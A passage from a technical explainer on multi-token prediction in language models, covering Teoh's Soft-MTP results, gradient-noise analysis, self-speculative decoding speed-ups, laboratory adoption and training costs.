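Meta's design keeps the total number of parameters constant, so each extra head takes one layer away from the next-token path. Small networks usually have fewer layers, so losing three probably hurts them more. This may explain part of the performance losses at small sizes, but it can't explain all of them, because next-token accuracy also fell in the LightMTP and Teoh experiments, where the next-token path kept its full depth.

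The LightMTP experiments set the amount of text in proportion to the number of parameters, counting the extra heads, so models with more heads trained on more text. The difference was largest in the smallest models, which have 12 layers. At that size, training with linear heads used 69 per cent more tokens than next-token training and produced higher scores, and *LightMTP* names the additional text as the most likely reason. In the 24-layer models the difference was 21 per cent, and the next-token model still scored higher on general tests. Even the 24-layer models trained on only about 9 to 11 billion tokens, roughly a tenth as many as the NextLat models, so the LightMTP results describe an early stage of training.

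Meta's and DeepSeek's objectives differ most in how they weight the extra losses. At a horizon of three, Meta's extra losses together count three times as much as the next-token loss. In DeepSeek-V3, the extra loss counts 0.1 to 0.3 times as much. Teoh varied the weight in a model with 332 million parameters and found that lowering it from 1 to 0.25 improved next-token loss but worsened the later predictions. A low weight may be why DeepSeek's module left text prediction unchanged in the trial models, if those models used weights like the final model's.

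None of these comparisons gives the next-token model extra training to match the computation spent on the additional predictions.

### Why extra predictions can hurt

An extra predictor sends an error signal into the trunk, and most of that signal may be of little use there. To explain the low rank of the output map, Teoh split it into $W^{\top}(p-q)$, which draws a module's prediction $p$ towards the model's own next-token prediction $q$, and the residual $W^{\top}(q-x)$, where $W$ is the output matrix and $x$ marks the token that actually came. If $\pi$ stands for the true probabilities, the residual splits further:

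$$W^{\top}(q-x) = W^{\top}(q-\pi) + W^{\top}(\pi-x)$$

The first term is the error in the model's next-token prediction, and the second is the chance involved in which token appeared.

Suppose that "New" is followed by "York" with a true probability of 0.8 and by "Orleans" otherwise. The model's next-token prediction gives "York" 0.75, and the module, which predicts from one position earlier, gives it 0.6. Training should raise the module's score for "York". But if the next word in a text is "Orleans", the gradient on that score is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, and training lowers the score because it moves against the gradient. The gradient's three parts, $p-q$, $q-\pi$ and $\pi-x$, are −0.15, −0.05 and +0.8. Only the last pushes the score in the wrong direction, but it outweighs the other two. When the next word is "York", the parts are −0.15, −0.05 and −0.2. Over many texts the last part averages to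 zero, so it only adds noise to training.

Ordinary next-token training contains the same kind of noise, and an extra module adds more, sending it to the hidden state at an earlier position. The main next-token loss already corrects the error in $q$ at the position where it occurs, so the residual duplicates that correction at the earlier position.

To measure the noise, Teoh computed gradients on 256 separate batches of text. The signal is the squared length of the average gradient, and the noise is the total variance around that average. In the trunk, the residual's ratio of signal to noise was 4.1 times lower than that of $W^{\top}(p-q)$ in the smallest model and 4.6 times lower in the largest. The residual also made up about 80 per cent of the signal that the modules sent to the trunk, at every size. Teoh calculated this share by projecting each part onto their sum:

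$$\text{share}_c = \frac{\langle g,\, g_c \rangle}{\|g\|^2}$$

Here $g$ is the modules' whole gradient and $g_c$ is one of its two parts. The 80 per cent figure excludes the gradient from the main next-token loss. It also comes from batches of four sequences, whereas each training step averaged the gradient over 256. Averaging over 64 times as much text reduces the variance by the same factor but doesn't change the signal, so the residual's share of an actual training step was probably lower.

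### Soft-MTP from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters

Teoh's variant Soft-MTP cancels the residual by changing the input to the next-token head at position $t+k$:

$$\tilde h_{t+k} = h_{t+k} + \text{sg}[h_t^k] - h_t^k$$

The vector $h_t^k$ is the output of the module that predicts the same token from position $t$, and sg is the stop-gradient. The last two terms are equal, so $\tilde h_{t+k}$ has the same value as $h_{t+k}$ and the prediction doesn't change. During the backward pass, however, the stop-gradient blocks one of them. The next-token loss then sends $-W^{\top}(q-x)$ to the module through the other, which removes the residual and leaves $W^{\top}(p-q)$. (With several modules and a loss weight, each correction needs a matching scale.)

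The drawback is bias, because the module now learns from the model's own predictions, including its mistakes. Teoh expects this bias to matter less as models improve, since $q$ moves closer to $\pi$ while the randomness of text stays the same.

He trained models of four sizes on 31.5 billion tokens of educational web text, with three DeepSeek-style modules:

| Parameters | Perplexity: next-token | Standard modules | Soft-MTP | Accuracy: next-token | Standard modules | Soft-MTP |
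| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 167 million | 15.23 | 15.98 | 15.95 | 47.42 | 46.84 | 46.91 |
| 332 million | 13.07 | 13.60 | 13.55 | 50.79 | 50.38 | 50.46 |
| 689 million | 11.44 | 11.83 | 11.72 | 54.79 | 54.47 | 55.01 |
| 1.2 billion | 10.57 | 10.89 | 10.74 | 56.75 | 56.80 | 57.31 |

Standard modules raised perplexity by 4.9 per cent in the smallest model and by 3.0 per cent in the largest. With Soft-MTP, the increase was 4.7 per cent in the smallest and 1.6 per cent in the largest. This trend is consistent with Meta's finding that extra predictions harm small models most, and with Teoh's argument that removing the residual helps more as models grow. Next-token training still had the lowest perplexity on this text at every size. On two other texts, the largest Soft-MTP model had slightly lower perplexity than the next-token model, at 17.49 against 17.50 on Wikipedia articles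 and 14.07 against 14.16 on LAMBADA.

At 1.2 billion parameters, Soft-MTP's average accuracy across eight tests is 0.56 points higher than that of next-token training. About three quarters of this gain comes from one test, OpenBookQA, where the score rose from 27.2 to 30.6. On the other seven tests, the average lead is 0.14 points.

For code and mathematics, Teoh discarded the modules and fine-tuned the largest models on next-token prediction alone, using 21 billion tokens of Python or 4.2 billion tokens of worked mathematics. The table includes KL-MTP, which also trains the output matrix on the model's own predictions.

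| Test | Next-token | Standard modules | KL-MTP | Soft-MTP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval, 16 attempts | 28.9 | 31.7 | 31.8 | 32.0 |
| HumanEval, 64 attempts | 39.0 | 40.9 | 41.5 | 43.9 |
| MBPP, 16 attempts | 47.8 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 47.9 |
| MBPP, 64 attempts | 58.8 | 59.8 | 59.6 | 61.0 |
| GSM8K | 47.7 | 48.6 | 50.3 | 49.7 |
| MATH-500 | 24.8 | 23.2 | 26.0 | 25.0 |

Even standard modules improved every code score here, although the model was much smaller than those in which Meta's heads began to help. Fine-tuning and the full-depth trunk may explain the difference. Soft-MTP's advantage over next-token training grows with the number of attempts, as Meta's did in some tests. The 4.9-point gap on HumanEval with 64 attempts equals eight exercises, and Teoh used the test scores to choose the best sampling temperature for each model.

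Soft-MTP's gain of 0.2 points on MATH-500 amounts to one problem out of 500. KL-MTP did better on both tests, so removing the residual seems to matter more than how it is removed. Teoh reports no repeated training runs. The perplexity results are more reliable because the methods rank in the same order at all four sizes.

### The gap at frontier scale

DeepSeek's larger trial model, the biggest in any of the comparisons above, trained on 540 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 has about three times as many parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, over 27 times as many. In Meta's experiments, going from 200 to 500 billion tokens reversed the result on GSM8K, so the trial results don't establish how the multi-token prediction module affected DeepSeek-V3's performance. DeepSeek's published ablations don't include a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained without the module.

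Teoh lists Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among newer models trained with multi-token prediction, but their developers may have wanted it for faster generation, so its use doesn't show that it improves accuracy. DeepSeek dropped it from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in favour of a drafting component trained afterwards. Teoh also cites technical reports in which two other large developers, NVIDIA and MiniMax, claim accuracy gains over next-token training, as DeepSeek does.

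No controlled ablation at the scale of the current largest models appears to be public. A convincing one would train the same network with and without the extra loss on trillions of tokens, and give the next-token version as much additional computation as the extra predictions use. Repeating this several times would be very expensive, but comparing checkpoints from a single pair of runs could show whether the difference grows or fades during training. Published results for objectives with a belief-state guarantee come from much smaller runs. NextLat's largest trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, and the Belief State Transformer has no benchmark results even at that size.

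## Inference speed and training cost

Extra predictors can speed up text generation even when they don't improve benchmark scores. An ordinary language model runs its network once for every token it generates. Each run loads the model's parameters from memory, and when the model is generating only a few texts at once, loading them takes longer than the arithmetic. A run that processes four tokens therefore takes little more time than a run that processes one. In self-speculative decoding, the extra predictors draft several tokens with little computation, and the model's own next-token predictor then checks them all in one run.

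### Draft, check and accept

Suppose a model with four heads has read "She moved to". Its next-token head chooses "New", and the three extra heads draft "York", "last" and "year". The next round goes as follows:

1. The program adds "New" and the three drafts to the text and runs the network once. All the input tokens are available, as in teacher forcing, so the network computes its next-token predictions at every position in parallel.
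2. The next-token head predicts "York" after "New", "last" after "New York" and "spring" after "New York last".
3. Comparing from left to right, the program accepts "York" and "last" but rejects "year", along with everything the network computed from it.
4. The program keeps "spring" as the next token, because the text before it contains only accepted tokens.
5. The extra heads at the position of "last" have already drafted the tokens after "spring", so the next round can begin.

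This round produced three tokens in a single run. If all three drafts had been correct, it would have produced four, because the next-token head also predicts the token after the last draft.

Let $a$ be the probability that a draft passes, given that all earlier drafts in the round have passed. With $k$ drafts, the expected number of tokens per round is

$$1 + a + a^2 + \cdots + a^k = \frac{1 - a^{k+1}}{1 - a}.$$

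To get the speed-up, divide this by the time a round takes relative to an ordinary step. If $a = 0.8$ and each draft adds 5 per cent to the time, the results are:

| Drafts per round | Expected tokens | Relative time | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.05 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 2.95 | 1.15 | 2.57 |
| 8 | 4.33 | 1.40 | 3.09 |
| 20 | 4.95 | 2.00 | 2.48 |

Longer drafts bring diminishing returns because a drafted token is kept only if all the earlier ones are accepted. At this acceptance rate, a round cannot produce more than five tokens on average, however long the draft is.

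### Why checking preserves the output

If the model always chooses its most probable token, the program keeps only tokens that the next-token head would have chosen after the same text. The output is therefore the same as without drafting, except in rare near-ties, where rounding errors can change which token is chosen.

When a model samples its tokens, a drafted token can be reasonable without matching the one the model would have drawn. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2023) gives a rule for this case. Let $p(x)$ be the drafter's probability for token $x$ and $q(x)$ the next-token head's. The program accepts a drafted token with probability $\min(1, q(x)/p(x))$. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to $\max(0, q(x) - p(x))$, the amount by which the drafter underestimated each token's probability.

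For example, suppose that after "New" the drafter gives "York" 0.6 and "Orleans" 0.4, while the next-token head gives them 0.75 and 0.25. The program always accepts a drafted "York". It accepts a drafted "Orleans" with probability 0.25/0.4, or 0.625, so "Orleans" appears with probability 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.25. In the remaining 0.15 of cases it rejects "Orleans" and must choose "York", the only token the drafter underestimated. "York" therefore appears with probability 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. In general,

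$$P(\text{output } x) = \min(p(x), q(x)) + \big[q(x) - \min(p(x), q(x))\big] = q(x).$$

The first term comes from accepted drafts and the second from replacements. A poor drafter slows generation down but leaves the distribution unchanged.

The overall acceptance rate in this example is 0.85. This is one minus the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Teoh measured an average distance of 0.260 on web text in his 1.2-billion-parameter model with three standard modules, which implies that about 74 per cent of drafts are accepted. With three drafts per round at that rate, the formula above gives 1.69 accepted drafts, compared with a measured 1.67.

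The guarantee covers only the effect of drafting on a given model's output. Training with extra heads may have changed the model's next-token probabilities, and checking the drafts does not undo that change.

### Measured speed-ups

The speed-ups below are relative to the same model generating one token at a time. Counts of accepted draft tokens exclude the token that the next-token head supplies in every round. Ranges span different kinds of text.

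| Model and drafter | Accepted drafts per round | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gloeckle and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | | |
| Three extra heads, code | 2.5 of 3 | 3.05 |
| Three extra heads, Wikipedia and books | 2.1 of 3 | 2.67–2.74 |
| Seven extra heads, bytes of code | 6.0 of 7 | 6.39 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3 | | |
| One module | 0.85–0.90 of 1 | 1.8 |
| Teoh and colleagues, 1.3 billion parameters | | |
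| Separate heads, horizon 1 | 0.91–0.97 of 1 | 1.38–1.40 |
| Separate heads, horizon 2 | 1.72–1.91 of 2 | 1.68–1.75 |
| JTP, horizon 2 | 1.84–1.89 of 2 | 1.88–1.90 |
| NextLat, horizon 2 | 2.83–4.86 of up to 10 | 2.38–3.32 |
| Teoh, 1.2 billion parameters | | |
| Three standard modules | 1.60–1.67 of 3 | 1.70–1.74 |
| Three modules, Soft-MTP | 1.64–1.70 of 3 | 1.73–1.76 |

Gloeckle and colleagues' models always generated the most probable token, and their code model completed 4,200 prompts of 512 tokens each. The results for two, three and four heads imply that the first drafted token was accepted in about 94 per cent of rounds, the first two in 84 per cent and all three in 72 per cent. Later drafts were less reliable, as expected, since their heads predict further ahead without access to the tokens in between. The speed-up stayed about the same at all batch sizes up to 42, the largest they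 tested. With much larger batches, arithmetic takes up more of the time, and checking rejected drafts slows generation more.

Comparing the speed-up of 6.4 for bytes with the speed-up of 3 for tokens requires a conversion, because the byte models' training data averaged about 2.7 bytes per token. An ordinary byte-level model therefore needs about 2.7 runs to write what a token-based model writes in one. If the runs take equally long, the byte model with drafting is about 2.4 times as fast as an ordinary token-based model, while the token-based model with drafting is about 3 times as fast. A byte model trained to predict 32 bytes reached a speed-up of 10.8, but it solved fewer programming exercises than the 8-byte model.

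DeepSeek-V3 drafts one token per round, so its speed-up cannot exceed 2. With an acceptance rate of 85 to 90 per cent, it produces 1.85 to 1.90 tokens per round. A speed-up of 1.8 therefore means each round takes only 3 to 6 per cent longer than an ordinary step.

The same calculation shows why speeds from different papers are hard to compare. On code, the first extra head's acceptance rate was 94 per cent in Gloeckle and colleagues' model and 97 per cent in Teoh and colleagues', but the speed-ups were 1.85 and 1.40. A round therefore took 5 per cent longer than an ordinary step in Gloeckle's model and 41 per cent longer in Teoh's. The two tests differed in model size, hardware, software and sampling method. Even within Teoh's experiments on web text, the speed-up fell from 1.90 in the smallest model to 1.74 in the largest, although accepted drafts rose from 1.52 to 1.67.

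### Drafting beyond the training horizon

NextLat drafts tokens by alternating between decoding a token and predicting the next hidden state with its dynamics model. The trunk runs only to verify the drafted tokens. The drafting loop has no fixed length, so a model trained with a horizon of one or two can draft ten tokens.

Many of those drafts pass. On books, NextLat averaged 4.86 accepted drafts per round with a horizon of two, and 3.64 even with a horizon of one. Some ten-token drafts passed in full. The KL loss probably helps, because it trains the dynamics model to match the token probabilities that determine whether a draft passes. In later work, Teoh and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the hidden states during training makes long drafts more robust.

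Teoh and colleagues tried draft lengths from 2 to 10 and reported the fastest for each kind of text, but limited separate heads and JTP to their training horizons, which favoured NextLat. Separate heads with a horizon of one had nearly every draft accepted, so they couldn't have gone much faster without drafting more tokens. Separate heads and JTP trained with a horizon of four were still slower than NextLat, even though they took more resources to train. NextLat's speed advantage therefore doesn't come only from the limit on draft length. However, the comparison leaves out DeepSeek's module, which could in principle also run repeatedly on its own output.

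Soft-MTP, which removes the noisy part of the modules' training signal, gives a much smaller gain. Averaged over five kinds of text, it was 1.4 to 1.5 per cent faster than standard modules at each of four model sizes. It was faster in every comparison, but a user would hardly notice the difference. KL-MTP, which also trains the output matrix on the model's own predictions, was as fast as Soft-MTP on web text at 1.2 billion parameters.

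### What a fast drafter reveals about the hidden state

A draft is accepted when it agrees with the model's own later prediction, whether or not that prediction is good, so a model that writes repetitive text is easy to speed up. Many accepted drafts are also tokens that are easy to predict without any plan for the text, such as the rest of a common phrase or a closing bracket.

A high acceptance rate doesn't require a complete hidden state either. In the two-bit example, a DeepSeek-style module can draft the second bit perfectly even if the hidden state at N omits the opening letter.

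NextLat's long drafts are better evidence because its dynamics model has no access to earlier positions. It drafts several tokens using only one hidden state and the tokens drafted so far, so the state must contain useful information about the near future. But fewer than five drafted tokens are accepted on average, so this is little evidence that the state contains information about the rest of the text.

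Developers can also add a drafter after ordinary next-token training. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (Apple, 2025) fine-tunes trained models to fill in several masked future tokens at once while preserving their original next-token behaviour. It reports speedups of nearly five times for code and mathematics and almost 2.5 times for ordinary chat. *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2026) also starts from a trained model and trains it to predict several tokens, using its own next-token predictions as the target. Because a model pre-trained only on next-token prediction can also learn to draft quickly, speed alone doesn't show that a multi-token objective improved the trunk.

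Some evidence suggests that earlier training helps. Gloeckle and colleagues report that heads trained from the start were much more accurate than heads added by simple fine-tuning, but they do not quantify the difference. In Stern and colleagues' translation model, training the trunk along with the heads increased the number of accepted tokens but reduced translation quality.

Adding the extra loss late did not consistently improve benchmark scores either. Gloeckle and colleagues continued training Meta's Llama 2 on 200 billion tokens of code with either one or four prediction heads. On HumanEval, the next-token version solved 31.4 per cent of the exercises in one attempt, compared with 27.9 to 29.0 per cent for three designs with four heads. One of those designs beat the next-token version on MBPP, with 42.5 against 39.6 per cent. Gloeckle and colleagues suspect that the new loss changes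 the trained network too abruptly for it to recover. The benchmark results concern output quality, so they don't conflict with the speed-ups from later fine-tuning.

A direct test would start with two models trained on the same text, one with the multi-token loss and one without. Both would be frozen, and identical new drafters would be trained on them. If the drafter on the multi-token model had more drafts accepted after equal training, the difference would have to come from the trunk or from how predictable the model's output is. Comparing the drafters on text that is equally predictable for both models would help separate these two causes. Teoh also considers it an open question how well drafters added later work on models that were not trained to predict further ahead.

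### Adoption by laboratories

DeepSeek-V3's success led many developers to adopt its modules. Teoh lists DeepSeek-V4, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, GLM-5, Kimi K3 and Qwen among the models trained with multi-token prediction, as well as models from Xiaomi, MiniMax, Meituan and the Ling team. Their reasons and their use of the modules differ:

- DeepSeek added the module to DeepSeek-V3 mainly to improve the main model. Drafting is optional.
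- NVIDIA reports better accuracy, but it has also worked on drafting. Nemotron 3 Ultra has an additional training phase called MTP Boosting, which brings the extra predictions closer to the model's own next-token probabilities. That phase would make little sense if NVIDIA meant to discard the modules.
- MiniMax, Xiaomi and GLM-5 use three extra predictors, according to Teoh. MiniMax reports an accuracy gain, while Teoh cites Xiaomi's work for faster reinforcement learning.
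- For Kimi K3 and Qwen, Teoh records the use of multi-token prediction but gives no separate reasons.

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates many attempted answers, called rollouts, and learns from their scores. Generating rollouts is often the slowest part of training, so faster decoding shortens training as well as users' waiting time. For example, if rollouts took 70 per cent of training time, generating them 1.8 times as fast would shorten training by about 31 per cent. Exact checking is particularly useful here because the rollouts still come from the model's own distribution, as the learning algorithm normally assumes. However, the model changes as it learns, so a drafter that doesn't change with it will gradually have fewer drafts accepted.

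The trend towards training these modules from the start may not last. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash replaced them with DSpark, a drafter that DeepSeek trains after pre-training. Medusa, EAGLE and DFlash are drafters of the same kind, which developers can change without repeating pre-training. This is a strong reason to leave pre-training alone if speed is the only aim. Teoh points to another possible reason to keep the extra loss. In small training projects with a fixed amount of text, such as NanoGPT Slowrun, it helped models learn more from the same data.

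### The cost of training

Teoh measured the cost of three DeepSeek-style modules in a model with 1.2 billion parameters, on one NVIDIA H200 GPU:

| Objective | Billion operations per token | Tokens per second | Peak memory, ordinary loss code | Peak memory, fused loss code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next-token prediction | 8.16 | 62,851 | 98.3 GB | 95.5 GB |
| Standard modules | 10.28 | 49,783 | 120.7 GB | 107.0 GB |
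| KL-MTP | 10.43 | 46,990 | 129.8 GB | 128.1 GB |
| Soft-MTP | 10.28 | 49,748 | 121.0 GB | 107.0 GB |

Standard modules reduce throughput by 21 per cent, so training on the same text takes 26 per cent longer. Fused loss code avoids storing a score for every vocabulary token at every position, which reduces the additional memory from 22 to 12 GB. KL-MTP benefits little from the fused code because it must compare two complete probability distributions. Soft-MTP avoids that comparison and needs practically the same resources as standard modules. The memory figures are for equal batch sizes, but Teoh measured throughput with the largest batch each method could fit.

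These percentages don't carry over directly to large models. DeepSeek-V3 adds a single module, which is much smaller relative to its trunk than three modules are relative to the trunk of a small model.

Teoh and colleagues compared training speeds for models with about 1.3 billion parameters on one NVIDIA B200 GPU. The table converts their steps per second into training time relative to next-token prediction, so 1.10 means 10 per cent longer:

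| Objective | Parameters in training (horizons 1, 2 and 8) | Time, horizon 1 | Horizon 2 | Horizon 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next-token prediction | 1.32 billion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Separate heads | 1.37, 1.42 and 1.72 billion | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.82 |
| JTP | 1.34 billion | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.53 |
| NextLat | 1.40 billion | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.79 |

Teoh and colleagues attribute JTP's apparent time saving at a horizon of one to the software that compiles the model. The BST took more than three times as long as next-token prediction.

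NextLat becomes slow at a horizon of eight because it must predict the hidden states one after another, whereas JTP computes its predictions in parallel. But NextLat doesn't need such a long horizon to generate text faster. With a horizon of two, it took 11 per cent longer to train than the next-token model and generated text 2.4 to 3.3 times faster. Separate heads with the same horizon took 20 per cent longer to train and generated text at most 1.75 times faster.

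The comparison omits peak memory, which may be NextLat's main unlisted overhead. Its KL loss, like KL-MTP's, compares two distributions over the whole vocabulary. Teoh developed Soft-MTP's method while looking for a way to make that loss more efficient, and says it also suits NextLat, which needs the KL signal only for the hidden states, not the output matrix.
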